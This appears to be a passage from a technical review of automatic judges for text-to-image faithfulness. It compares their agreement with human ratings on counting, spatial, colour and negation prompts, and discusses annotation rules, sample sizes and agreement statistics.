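| Judge | Correlation, resampled | Correlation, controlled | Accuracy, resampled | Accuracy, controlled |
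|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.16 | 0.18 | 54.4% | 67.2% |
| TIFA | 0.34 | 0.32 | 41.7% | 53.2% |
| DSG | 0.47 | 0.45 | 49.6% | 58.1% |
| VQAScore | 0.54 | 0.57 | 73.1% | 76.5% |
| Gecko | 0.58 | 0.59 | 72.2% | 78.8% |

DSG easily beat CLIPScore on ratings but lost to it on side-by-side choices. One likely reason is that DSG's rounded answers often give two images the same score, and a tie can't match a human preference. VQAScore and Gecko, which shared a newer backbone, were each more accurate than the other on one of the two prompt sets. Despite its respectable accuracy, CLIPScore reversed two of the six comparisons between whole generators.

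Wiles and colleagues reduced the conflicts between formats by keeping only prompts on which annotators mostly agreed, 531 from the resampled set and 725 from the controlled one. On the remaining controlled prompts, all four formats ranked the generators in the same order. But this filter is risky for comparing prompt types. Prompts with high agreement were short, such as "five cats" and "a red motorcycle", while those with high disagreement included one that placed soup behind one object, left of a second and below a third. Filtering could remove the hard spatial prompts and keep nearly all the colour prompts. Flagging disputed images and reporting results with and without them is safer.

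### What annotators need to know

Many disagreements between annotators come from cases the instructions don't settle. A pilot of perhaps 30 images per prompt type will expose most of these cases. The rules below are conventions, and other rules would work as long as every annotator follows the same ones.

| Prompt type | Case to settle | Workable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | Half-hidden or cropped objects | Count an object if enough of it shows to identify it |
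| Counting | Reflections and pictures | Leave them out unless the prompt mentions them |
| Spatial relation | Whose left | The viewer's, unless the prompt says otherwise, as in "on the dog's left" |
| Spatial relation | "In front of" a car that faces sideways | Nearer to the viewer, whichever way the car faces |
| Attribute binding | An object with several colours | Use the colour that covers most of it |
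| Attribute binding | An extra black dog in "a brown dog and a black cat" | Fail the image, since the prompt describes one dog |
| Negation | A framed photo of a dog in "a room with no dogs" | Pass the image if pictures don't count as dogs in counting prompts |

The rules have to be consistent across prompt types. Suppose a photo of a dog in the image does not count towards "two dogs" but does break "no dogs". The standard is then stricter for negation prompts, and a judge that applies one rule to both types will look biased. The rules must also cover toys, because a purple teddy bear satisfies "a purple bear" only if a toy bear counts as a bear.

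Image quality can affect annotators' answers even when nobody asks about it. In the Gecko study, two annotators gave a faithful image for "A giraffe stands in the field" a 5 and a third gave it a 4, possibly because the picture was in shades of grey. A separate question about quality, like the one Kamath and colleagues used, lets annotators record such complaints separately. The instructions can also say that a distorted leg matters only if it makes the animal unrecognisable or breaks something the prompt asked for. Including a few ugly but faithful images and a few attractive but unfaithful ones shows whether annotators follow these instructions.

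A "can't tell" option is also useful, for instance when a crowd is too blurred to count. Without it, annotators have to guess, and their guesses look like real verdicts.

### Which images to label, and how many

The images should come from several generators, because a judge may handle one generator's style better than another's. Each generator should supply images for every prompt type. If all the wrong colours came from one old model, a judge that gave low scores to that model's style would seem good at spotting wrong colours.

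Every prompt type also needs enough faithful and unfaithful images. If 95% of images for colour prompts pass, a sample of 300 contains only about 15 failures, too few to show how well the judge catches wrong colours. Finding 100 failures would take about 2,000 such images, or about 200 from a generator that fails half the time. The evaluator can label a random sample to estimate pass rates, then add images from weaker generators for every type, keeping them out of those estimates. Using the judge's own low scores to find extra failures would defeat the purpose, because it would mostly find errors the judge already catches.

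The number of images depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose the true pass rates are 80% for colours and 70% for counting. For two separate samples of equal size, the usual estimate of the number needed per type is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two pass rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The result is 7.84 × 0.37 ÷ 0.01, or 291 labelled prompt-image pairs per type. Detecting a ten-point gap takes fewer pairs near the top of the scale (138 for pass rates of 95% and 85%) and more in the middle (389 for 55% and 45%).

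Real studies usually need more than this. Each row below changes one assumption in the 80% and 70% example.

| Complication | Pairs needed per type |
|---|---|
| None | 291 |
| Comparing all four types with each other, which takes six tests | about 450 |
| 10% of labels are wrong, in both directions | about 510 |
| Four images per prompt, with a correlation of 0.3 between their results | about 550 |
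| Comparing how often the judge passes faithful images, when only half the images are faithful | about 580 |

Collecting 600 pairs per type, or 2,400 for all four, would be enough to handle any one of these complications but not all of them together. The correlation matters whenever several generators draw the same prompts, because a hard prompt tends to be hard for all of them. Many existing benchmarks have far fewer pairs for some types. For example, Gecko's language-complexity skill has only 19 negation prompts, which gives 76 images from four generators.

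More images won't help if annotators make more mistakes on one prompt type than another. Suppose 80% of images are faithful in both types, but annotators mislabel 2% of colour images and 10% of counting images. The measured pass rates would be 78.8% and 74.0%, a gap of almost five points caused entirely by annotator error. The same errors can distort a test for DIF. Taking the majority label of three annotators on counting images would cut a 10% error rate to about 3%, if their mistakes are independent.

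### Pairs with a known better image

Another approach avoids human ratings. Researchers introduce an error into a faithful image and test whether the judge scores the damaged version lower. People still have to check that the error is real.

*Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (Saxon, Jahara and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early collection of this kind, T2IScoreScore, which has 165 graded sets. Each set has one prompt and 4 to 76 images, grouped by the number and type of errors. For "a Christmas tree with lights and a teddy bear", an image without the teddy bear has one error. Some sets contain images generated from deliberately altered prompts, some contain stock photographs, and some contain images with errors that generators made on their own. Three annotators checked every set.

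Saxon and colleagues measured whether each judge's scores fell as errors accumulated, on a scale where 100 means perfect order. CLIPScore averaged 71.4 and TIFA with its recommended backbone 71.0, while DSG with GPT-4V reached 79.6. On errors that generators had made on their own, CLIPScore scored 69.3, higher than most versions of TIFA and DSG. These backbones are now outdated. The grading is also limited because it counts a missing bear and a wrong colour as one error each, whether or not people consider them equally serious.

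*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) presents FOCUS, which tests much newer judges. FOCUS has over 4,000 edited cases, 2,363 of them about generated images and the rest about text describing images. To make the image cases, Gemini 3 Pro Image drew a picture for each of 750 prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote an instruction to introduce an error, such as moving a knife from the right of a basket to the left, and the image model carried it out. Human reviewers kept edits that did subtle but real damage, and labelled another 519 as harmless because the image still matched its prompt.

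Khan and colleagues tested four judges: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. The judges scored single images, chose between the original and the edited version, or scored the edited version with the original as a reference. An error counted as undetected if the single-image score stayed the same, if the judge failed to choose the original alone from a pair, or if the edited image got full marks when scored with a reference. The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest of the four judges. An ideal judge would have 0% in the first column of figures and 100% in the second.

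| Way of asking | Damaging edits undetected | Harmless edits with no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Single image, plain instructions | 46–55% | 55–68% |
| Single image, named criteria | 33–47% | 43–60% |
| Pair, plain instructions | 32–36% | 20–35% |
| Pair, named criteria | 18–26% | 11–19% |
| Single image with a reference | 22–30% | 30–36% |

Khan and colleagues recommend comparing pairs with named criteria because this method missed the fewest errors. That result is less impressive because, with the same method, harmless edits affected the verdict in 81 to 89% of cases, compared with 74 to 82% for damaging edits. The judges may have been reacting to traces of the editing or small differences in appearance. Khan and colleagues suggest that judges tend to pick a winner even when both images are equally good. Any test with edited pairs therefore needs harmless edits as a control.

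FOCUS contains 84 edits that add or remove objects, 98 that change attributes, 86 that change spatial arrangements and 82 that break an explicit constraint, such as "no cars". Khan and colleagues group all four types under "visual fidelity", together with substituted objects and distorted scale, and do not report how often each type went undetected. Among their broader categories, violations of physics and common sense were the hardest to detect, both in single images and in pairs. The data are public, so anyone can calculate the missing rates, but with 84 cases, a rate of 30% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

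Even a larger set of pairs could not show that a judge treats prompt types equally. Pairs test the ordering condition, which is that the score falls when an image gets worse, but they don't test whether a correct count and a correct colour get the same score. The rates of undetected edits also can't show which prompt type a judge handles worst, because the edits are not equally visible. For example, adding a second banana changes a picture far more than turning a matte vase glossy.

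Edited pairs also differ from the images a judge normally evaluates. The two images are almost identical, and the single error comes from an instruction instead of reflecting the mistakes a generator usually makes. When Khan and colleagues replaced the reference with a different correct image, undetected errors fell from 22% to 16% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 28% to 17% for Qwen3.5, so the resemblance seems to have caused some of the misses.

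The "known" answer also depends on a convention. For the prompt "A ripe yellow banana resting on a stainless steel countertop", FOCUS counts a second banana as an error, but a rule like GenEval's, which accepts the requested number of objects or more, would pass a picture with either one banana or two.

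## Comparing agreement with humans across prompt types

Once people have labelled images for every prompt type, an evaluator can measure how well a judge agrees with them on each type. Researchers commonly use four statistics, which measure different things.

| Statistic | How to compute it | Question it answers | Value at chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | Rank the images by human rating and by judge score, then correlate the ranks | Do images that people rate higher tend to score higher? | 0 |
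| AUROC | Pair every faithful image with every unfaithful one and count how often the faithful one scores higher, with ties as half | Do the scores separate faithful from unfaithful images? | 0.5 |
| Pairwise accuracy | Take pairs that people have compared, usually from one prompt, and count how often the judge prefers the same image | Can the judge pick the better image? | 0.5 |
| Cohen's kappa | Turn the scores into pass or fail with a cut-off, compare them with human verdicts and correct for chance | Does the judge pass the same images as people? | 0 |

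AUROC is short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The formula for kappa is

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of images where the judge and the annotators give the same verdict. *p*ₑ is the share where they would agree by chance, given how many images each passes.

The first three statistics depend only on the order of the scores, so within one prompt type they test only the ordering condition. Suppose the judge from Case B gives every faithful colour image 0.90, every faithful counting image 0.60 and every unfaithful image 0.10. Its AUROC is 1 on both types. With a single cut-off of 0.7, its kappa is 1 on colours but 0 on counts, because it marks every counting image unfaithful. An evaluator who chose the best cut-off for each type separately would get a kappa of 1 on both and miss the problem.

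### Results by prompt type

Kasaei and colleagues compared twelve judges with human ratings on 2,400 images in eight categories. The prompts, images and ratings came from an existing benchmark, T2I-CompBench++. The table gives Spearman correlations for six of the judges in five of the categories. DA Score is a decomposed judge that uses questions about each object and its attributes.

| Judge | Colour | Texture | 2D spatial | 3D spatial | Counting |
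|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA Score | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| ImageReward | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| VQAScore | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| DSG | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| TIFA | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| CLIPScore | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.22 |

A different metric has the highest correlation in each column, but some of the leads are too small to be reliable. If the images are split evenly, each category has 300, and a correlation of 0.45 has a margin of error of about 0.09. TIFA's lead of 0.04 over ImageReward on counting could easily be noise, but DA Score's drop from 0.77 on colours to 0.32 on 2D relations is far too large to be noise.

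Most judges also tend to agree with humans more on the same categories. The ten judges that use the prompt have an average correlation of 0.61 on texture but only 0.38 on shape. These judges work in very different ways, so the gap may come from the images or the ratings. Aesthetic Score, one of the two judges that don't use the prompt, still reached 0.20 on shape, so a correlation of that size is not evidence that a judge measures faithfulness.

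Kasaei and colleagues also fitted a regression in each category to predict the human ratings from all twelve scores. PickScore's coefficient was 2.5 for colours and −2.8 for 3D relations. The scores are so correlated with each other that these coefficients are hard to interpret, which makes the coefficients a poor basis for choosing a judge for each prompt type.

All the images came from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2 and from four methods of the same period, so the ranking may not hold for current images. Generators from 2022 and 2023 often left out whole objects, and a judge that detects a missing dog may still fail to detect a sixth bird when the prompt asks for five.

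Ramos and colleagues made a more controlled comparison in October 2026 by running every judge on the same backbone, Qwen3.5-27B. In GenAI-Bench, each prompt has six rated images and tags for the skills it requires. "Differentiation" prompts describe similar objects that differ in some respect. The figures are again Spearman correlations.

| Skill | VQAScore | Soft-TIFA | DSG | DEPICT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
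| Attribute | 0.700 | 0.594 | 0.562 | 0.726 |
| Spatial relation | 0.690 | 0.610 | 0.571 | 0.720 |
| Counting | 0.596 | 0.534 | 0.472 | 0.633 |
| Negation | 0.534 | 0.062 | 0.260 | 0.601 |
| Differentiation | 0.498 | 0.500 | 0.423 | 0.567 |

VQAScore's correlation with human judgments is about the same for attributes and spatial relations, but lower for counting and negation. Soft-TIFA's correlation almost disappears on negation, because it scores "yes" as the correct answer even to questions about things the prompt excludes. DEPICT has the highest correlation of any metric for every prompt type, though its own correlations are lowest on differentiation, negation and counting.

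The tags apply to whole prompts, and one prompt can have several. Low agreement on prompts tagged for counting therefore doesn't prove that the judge miscounts, since the judge and humans could disagree about another part of those prompts. *EvalMuse-40K* (2024) instead measured accuracy on individual elements and found counts comparatively easy to judge, even though generators often get them wrong.

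The mix of prompts can also affect which judge agrees better with people. Kamath and colleagues found that Soft-TIFA did better than VQAScore on GenEval 2, while VQAScore did better on GenAI-Bench. GenEval 2's templates have no negation. On GenAI-Bench prompts that need only basic skills, which exclude counting and negation, the two judges agree with people almost equally well, at 0.661 for Soft-TIFA and 0.685 for VQAScore.

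### Newer images and other tests

In *CROC*, Leiter, Asano and colleagues (2025) used pairs with a known answer instead of ratings. They wrote 280 prompts in eight difficult categories and a contrasting version of each, such as one with a different body part. They generated 56,000 images, and one person removed more than half for not fitting their prompts. A judge passes a test if it scores a matching image above a contrasting one. On a scale from −1 (always wrong) to 1 (always right), with 0 for guessing, VQAScore and the similar CROCScore averaged at least 0.7. CLIPScore, PickScore and three other judges averaged 0.4 or less.

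The gap was much smaller when Leiter and colleagues kept the image and changed the text. Embedding judges even beat the question-based ones on shapes and actions. Someone choosing between generated images needs the results for changed images, and so should check which version a reported accuracy refers to. Results also varied by category, and BVQA, a decomposed judge, did worse than guessing on spatial relations.

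*SANEval* (Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) tested three judges that rely on object detectors. The images came from newer generators such as Imagen 4.0 Ultra and GPT Image 1, and four annotators rated 100 images per category on a scale of 1 to 5. The table shows Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two sets of values follow a straight line.

| Judge | Spatial | Counting | Colour | Shape | Texture |
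|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANEval | 0.262 | 0.241 | 0.232 | 0.212 | 0.125 |
| CompBench++ | 0.034 | −0.249 | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.113 |
| GenEval | 0.050 | −0.220 | 0.066 | 0.001 | 0.080 |

With 100 images, each figure has a margin of error of almost 0.2, so SANEval's differences between categories could be noise. The negative figures for counting are just large enough to suggest that the two older judges tended to give better images lower scores.

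Even SANEval's modest agreement with humans depends on rounding each image's average human rating to a whole number, as Pramanik and colleagues did. Without the rounding, SANEval's overall correlation dropped from 0.222 to 0.104. They also compared SANEval with CompBench++ directly and found slightly negative rank correlations, −0.21 on spatial relations and −0.15 on counting, although two good measures of faithfulness would be expected to correlate positively.

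Their results also show that correlations can miss differences in average scores. For GPT Image 1, SANEval averaged 0.30 on shape and 0.60 on counting, while the human summary scores were 0.85 and 0.89. The scales and sets of images differ, so these gaps are only rough, but the judge seems to score shape much further below the human scores than counting. Its correlation with people is almost the same for both.

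Judges based on recent vision-language models do better, at least on narrow questions. *Order Is Not Layout* (2026) tests whether the order of words in a prompt affects where generators place things. On 2,400 labelled outputs from nine generators, the judges' kappa ranged from 0.47 for LLaVA-Critic-R1-7B to 0.81 for Qwen3-VL-8B. The choice of underlying model can therefore matter as much as the prompt type.

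*Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues, 2026) compared the judgments of Molmo2-8B, Qwen-3.5-9B and ChatGPT-5 with those of people on each skill. Agreement was moderate to strong on most factual skills, but weaker on counting and scenes with several objects. The study used 43 prompts to cover 18 skills, which is too few prompts to compare the skills precisely.

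### Why agreement can fall when the judge is no worse

Four features of the data can make a judge agree less with people on one prompt type than on others, even if it measures the same construct equally well on every type.

A restricted range of ratings can lower a judge's correlation with humans even when the judge's errors stay the same size. Suppose a judge's score equals the true rating plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.75. If the true ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the Pearson correlation is 1 / √(1² + 0.75²) = 0.80. If a stronger generator makes images of more even quality, and the standard deviation of the true ratings drops to 0.5, the correlation falls to 0.55.

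Unequal pass rates distort kappa much as they distort Krippendorff's alpha. For example, a judge might be right on 90% of faithful images and 90% of unfaithful ones.

| | Half the images faithful | 95% of the images faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict as people (*p*ₒ) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Expected by chance (*p*ₑ) | 0.50 | 0.824 |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Share of rejected images that are unfaithful | 90% | 32% |

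If 95% of colour images and half of counting images are faithful, this judge's kappa will be much lower on colours, even though its error rates and its AUROC of 0.90 are the same for both. The lower kappa still matters in practice, because when almost every image is faithful, most of the judge's rejections are mistakes.

Plain accuracy can hide a judge's errors when the same answer is correct for most images. *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports that a vision-language model and human annotators agreed on 91% of 120 images about whether an excluded concept was absent. That result is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the images really lacked the concept. If 90% did, a judge that always answered "absent" would have done almost as well. Reporting the judge's accuracy separately for faithful and unfaithful images avoids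 this problem.

Noisy human labels also lower agreement. The usual approximation is

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between images. A judge with a true correlation of 0.80 will show a correlation of 0.76 on a prompt type with a reliability of 0.90, but only 0.62 on one with a reliability of 0.60. The annotation format can cause such differences in reliability. When Eldesokey and colleagues asked six annotators whether the writing in an image was correct, yes/no answers gave a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63. Having the same annotators mark each word separately raised it to 0.89.

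*ImagenWorld* (2026) reports how well people agree with each other alongside how well the judge agrees with them. On visual defects, the judge agreed with people less than they agreed with each other. It did best on relevance to the prompt. This comparison is worth making for every prompt type, because a judge can hardly be expected to predict ratings that people disagree on.

Label noise does not explain the low correlations in SANEval's study, because the average of the four ratings had a reliability of 0.97. A restricted range may partly explain them, since the ratings averaged about 4 out of 5, but the high reliability also means that the annotators saw clear differences between images.

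The last of the four is scores that bunch near 1. Suppose people rate images on five levels, and a judge identifies the lowest two correctly but gives 1.00 to everything above them. If the images are spread evenly over the five levels, the Spearman correlation is 0.89. If a newer generator's images all fall in the top three levels, every image gets 1.00, so the correlation is undefined and the same judge is no longer useful. Unlike the other three, this is a real weakness of the judge, and it can appear on an easy prompt type while agreement on a harder type is still good.

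Lower agreement with humans on one prompt type is therefore a reason to investigate. Before attributing it to the judge, an evaluator can check whether the types differ in the spread of human ratings, the pass rate, the agreement among annotators or the share of images with the top score. The comparison is fairer when the samples from each type have similar pass rates and kinds of error. A test for differential item functioning (DIF) goes further by comparing scores across types at the same level of faithfulness.

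### What pooled figures hide

An agreement figure pooled across all prompt types can be higher or lower than the figure for any single type. The example below uses two invented judges and equal numbers of colour and counting images.

| | AUROC on colours | AUROC on counts | AUROC on both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge P | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Judge Q | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Judge P gives every colour image 0.9 and every counting image 0.5, so its scores don't distinguish faithful images from unfaithful ones within either type. But 90% of the colour images are faithful and only 30% of the counting images are. When the two types are pooled, the higher score usually goes to a faithful image, so the scores agree with human judgements only because of the difference between the types.

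Half the images of each type are faithful, and within each type Judge Q scores every faithful image above every unfaithful one. Faithful colour images get 0.9 and unfaithful ones 0.6, while faithful counting images get 0.5 and unfaithful ones 0.2. An unfaithful colour image therefore scores higher than a faithful counting image, which lowers the pooled figure. The pooled figure hides the good agreement within each type, but it reveals a failure of the equal-scores condition that the separate figures cannot show, so reporting both is more informative than reporting either alone.

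A judge's overall correlation with human ratings can hide weak agreement on some types of prompt. Soft-TIFA's correlation is 0.546 on all of GenAI-Bench but only 0.062 on negation. *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.87 between a judge based on Gemini 3 Flash and human labels on 500 images. Agreement was closest on prompts about objects and weaker on those that depended on rendered text and fine layout. The annotators also used the judge's checklist and rubric, which probably raised the overall correlation.

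Pooling images from different prompts causes the same problem within a single prompt type. A judge can correlate well with human ratings by giving low scores to all images from hard prompts, even if it can't rank the images from any one prompt. Pairwise accuracy on images from the same prompt directly measures the ranking that matters for selection and training.

### Intervals for differences between types

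Ramos and colleagues give confidence intervals for DEPICT's lead over the best other judge on each skill. On negation, for example, the lead is 0.066 and the interval excludes zero. These intervals compare two judges on the same prompts. They don't show whether VQAScore's drop from 0.700 on attributes to 0.596 on counting is larger than chance would produce. That needs an interval for the difference between types, which a bootstrap can provide:

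1. Draw prompts at random from each type, allowing repeats, until each sample has as many prompts as the original. Keep all the images that belong to each prompt.
2. Compute the chosen statistic for each type and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

Resampling should draw prompts rather than individual images, because drawing images would treat six images made from the same hard prompt as independent and make the interval too narrow. When prompts can have several tags, as in GenAI-Bench, each repetition should draw one sample from the whole benchmark and use it to compute the figures for both prompt types, so that the calculation accounts for the prompts they share.

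If a judge's correlation with human ratings is 0.70 for one prompt type and 0.60 for another, the difference has a margin of error of about 0.10 with 300 independent images per type, and about 0.17 with 100. A gap of 0.10 is therefore barely detectable with 300 images per type. Checking whether the two correlations' confidence intervals overlap is a poor substitute for calculating this margin, because the intervals can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant.

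### How the early criticisms have held up

High agreement with people can also come from shortcuts. In 2024, Ross and colleagues looked for shortcuts in CLIPScore, TIFA, DSG and VPEval, a decomposed judge that also uses an object detector. Llama 2 wrote the questions and BLIP-2 answered most of them. Both models are long outdated, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but three of the criticisms are still worth checking.

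The first concern was that scores fell as prompts got longer and produced more questions. On captions from the photo collection MS-COCO, the rank correlation between score and length ranged from −0.45 to −0.74 for TIFA and from −0.74 to −0.94 for DSG. Real photographs paired with their own captions still gave −0.45 for TIFA and −0.74 for DSG, so weak image generators cannot be the only cause. The correlation with the number of questions was even stronger, at −0.92 or stronger for all three question-based judges.

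These figures probably overstate the effect on individual images. For real photographs, Ross and colleagues report a correlation of 0.29 between CLIPScore and prompt length, which was not significant. A correlation that large across more than 11,000 individual images would be highly significant, so they seem to have correlated the averages for each prompt length. Averaging removes most of the scatter between images and can make a weak relationship look very strong.

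A second concern was the bias towards "yes". Ramos and colleagues later confirmed that expecting "yes" to every question is a serious flaw. They tested judges on NegBench, where the task is to pick the right caption for a photo from four options, some of them with negations. Soft-TIFA was right 19.1% of the time, which is worse than guessing. DEPICT, which used the same questions and backbone but compared the answers from the image with those from the caption, was right 88.3% of the time. The flaw was in the scoring rule, so a better backbone does not fix a judge that still treats "yes" as the right answer to every question.

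The third concern was that scores depended too little on the image. Scores hardly correlated with how concrete or easy to picture the prompt's words were, but this is weak evidence because those are properties of the words, not the image. Replacing the image with a random one made scores drop sharply, so the judges did use the image to some extent. The most worrying result was that a language model answering the questions without any image scored almost as high as the full judges, because the expected answers were so predictable.

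Current judges have largely overcome this third problem. On Winoground, a judge passes the image test if it scores each of two captions higher with the matching image than with the other. A judge that ignored the images would give each caption the same score with either image, so it would always fail. With Qwen3.5-27B as the backbone, VQAScore passed 82.8% of the tests and Soft-TIFA passed 71.8%. DSG, which rounds its answers, passed only 46.5%.

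The effect of prompt length is less settled. Newer backbones may make fewer mistakes on each question, but long prompts still give a judge more chances to make one. Long prompts are also harder for generators, and agreement statistics can't show whether lower scores come from judge errors or generator errors. To separate the two, an evaluator has to compare the scores of equally faithful images from short and long prompts.

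## Judging counts and spatial relations

When a judge and people disagree about a count, the judge may be wrong, or the image may have no definite count. Spatial prompts have the same problem, since two people can disagree about what "left of the dog" means. Knowing how each kind of judge derives a number or position from an image helps in interpreting these disagreements.

### Why exact numbers get lost

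Embedding judges have the least information about counts. CLIP's training rarely requires more than recognising the objects, so it did little to teach the model to tell six birds from seven. *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023) noted that such models only partly capture the number of objects. CLIP's text embeddings also distinguish quantities poorly. *Can CLIP Count Stars?* (2024) reports that the vectors for neighbouring quantities are very similar, and that "zero" is the quantity word closest to both "fewer" and "more".

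Crowded images make this worse, because one vector has to represent everything in them. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) compared photographs with the labels of the objects they contained. The more labelled objects a photograph had, the further its vector was from each label's vector. Beyond six to eight objects, photographs were about as far from their labels as images of random noise were.

A vision-language backbone keeps many vectors for different parts of the image, so it can count better, but it is often off by one. *Counting Circuits* (2026) attributes such near misses to hidden objects, unclear boundaries and the limit on how many objects can be recognised at a glance. In *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly accuracy falls as counts rise by giving 288 real photographs to four open models, with four versions of the instructions.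 The figures are averages over all 16 combinations of model and instructions.

| Objects in the photograph | Exactly right | Right or off by one |
|---|---|---|
| 7–10 | 48% | 84% |
| 11–20 | 25% | 57% |
| 21–50 | 11% | 20% |

This helps explain why a backbone may answer "yes" when asked whether a picture of six birds shows seven. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.5 to six birds and 0.3 to seven. It correctly answers "six" when asked how many birds there are. If asked whether there are seven, it should give "yes" a probability of 0.3. But the question suggests seven, the picture does contain birds, and backbones are often biased towards "yes", so the probability may well exceed 0.5. Even at 0.3, a judge that uses probabilities as scores gives the wrong image partial credit.

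Li and colleagues tested this kind of question on 1,140 generated images whose objects people could count. They asked Qwen3.5-27B whether each image had exactly *k* objects, for about five values of *k*, and 97.1% of the answers were right. A model that always said "no" would have scored 80%, though, because only one answer per image should be "yes". Qwen3.5-27B accepted the true number and no other for 90.4% of images. This share was 100% for chairs but 63% for the drawer fronts of a dresser.

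When the same model had to state the number itself, it was right on 96.3% of a larger set of countable images. The two results are only loosely comparable, because the images differed and the first test required several correct answers per image. Still, they suggest that it is better to ask the model "how many?" and have a program compare the answer with the prompt.

Stronger models also miscount some objects. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, leading models in spring 2026, counted clover leaflets correctly in only 60% and 57% of countable images, respectively. When they were wrong, they usually counted too many.

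### GenEval's count rule and its 2023 results

*GENEVAL* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) counts the boxes drawn by Mask2Former, an object detector trained to find 80 kinds of everyday object. Its counting prompts ask for two, three or four objects, and an image passes if the number of boxes equals the number requested. This is stricter than the rule that Zhang and Liu examined, which accepts extra objects, so anyone who reports a GenEval counting score should say which rule they used.

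The counting task includes only objects detected with more than 90% confidence, while the other tasks use a threshold of 30%. At 30%, the detector drew too many boxes around groups of similar objects, and raising the threshold increased agreement with human counts from a kappa of 0.37 to 0.65. As a result, a dog detected with 60% confidence is treated as present when the prompt is "a dog and a cat" but not when it is "two dogs".

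Ghosh and colleagues collected five sets of answers for each of 1,200 images, which came from two generators and a web image search. The CLIPScore figures are for the strongest of the four CLIP models they tried.

| Task | GenEval and people | CLIPScore and people | People with each other | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 95.3% | 98.6% | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Two objects | 79.9% | 82.8% | 87.2% | 93.1% |
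| Counting | 82.3% | 73.4% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| Colours | 80.8% | 82.7% | 85.4% | 92.1% |
| Position | 82.3% | 68.2% | 79.7% | 88.5% |
| Attribute binding | 79.9% | 73.2% | 85.3% | 92.0% |

The last column, which is not from the paper, estimates how often a perfect judge would match a single annotator. If annotators give yes/no verdicts and each is independently right with probability *q*, two of them agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². Annotators agreed with each other 90.1% of the time on counting, which implies that *q* is about 94.8%. GenEval agrees with annotators equally often on counting and position, but that is 12 points below the estimate for a perfect judge on counting and 6 points below it on position. Disagreement among annotators therefore accounts for more of GenEval's mismatches on position than on counting.

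Ghosh and colleagues report that GenEval beat CLIPScore by 22 points on counting. That comparison used the CLIP model from the original CLIPScore, and the lead was 9 points against the strongest CLIP model. GenEval was known to fail on overlapping objects, whose bounding boxes can merge, and on clip art, which looks unlike the photographs its detector was trained on. These results are now mainly of historical interest because GenEval has become less accurate on newer generators.

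### Why some studies find counting easy to judge

Counting looks harder to judge than spatial relations in *EvalMuse-40K*, although the paper found counts comparatively easy. The best judge, FGA-BLIP2, was right on 79.7% of counting elements and 72.8% of spatial ones. But people found only 28.3% of the counting elements correct, so a judge that always answered "no" would have been right about 72% of the time. The spatial elements were split almost evenly, so a fixed answer would have been right about 51% of the time. FGA-BLIP2 beat the fixed answer by 8 points on counts and 22 on spatial relations.

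FGA-BLIP2 also had an advantage because it was fine-tuned on the benchmark's own training labels. The study tested nine other combinations of method and backbone without such training, and none scored above 72% on counts.

A second encouraging result comes from pictures for teaching arithmetic. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Text-to-Image Models for Generating Visual Representations*, asked generators to illustrate equations such as 6 + 7 = 13 with everyday objects, using quantities up to 20. They checked the images with CountGD, a model built for counting, and fixed rules for how the objects should be grouped, because they considered vision-language judges unreliable at counting. On 216 images, kappa between the automatic and human verdicts was 0.96. The only disagreement was on one of the ten images with quantities up to 5.

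This is strong evidence that the checker works on such pictures, but weaker evidence that it catches near misses. A kappa of 0.96 with a single disagreement implies that only about 13 to 15 of the images were correct. The checker rejected the other 200 or so, many of which may have been wrong by several objects.

| Study | Requested numbers | Judge | Result | Score of a fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
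| *EvalMuse-40K* | 0–6 in the prompts written to test counting | FGA-BLIP2, fine-tuned on similar labels | 79.7% of elements | about 72% |
| Wang, Chen and colleagues | up to 20 | CountGD, built for counting | 99.5% of images | about 94% |
| Li and colleagues | 2–6 | Qwen3.5-27B, asked "exactly *k*?" | 97.1% of answers | 80% |

These results are compatible with the weaker correlations on counting in other studies. Accuracy on pass/fail verdicts can be high when most images fail, but a correlation also depends on how the judge ranks images between clear passes and clear failures. Small numbers make counting easier, as do the separate, familiar objects in a teaching picture. In the study by Li and colleagues, the kind of object mattered a great deal even though no prompt asked for more than six objects.

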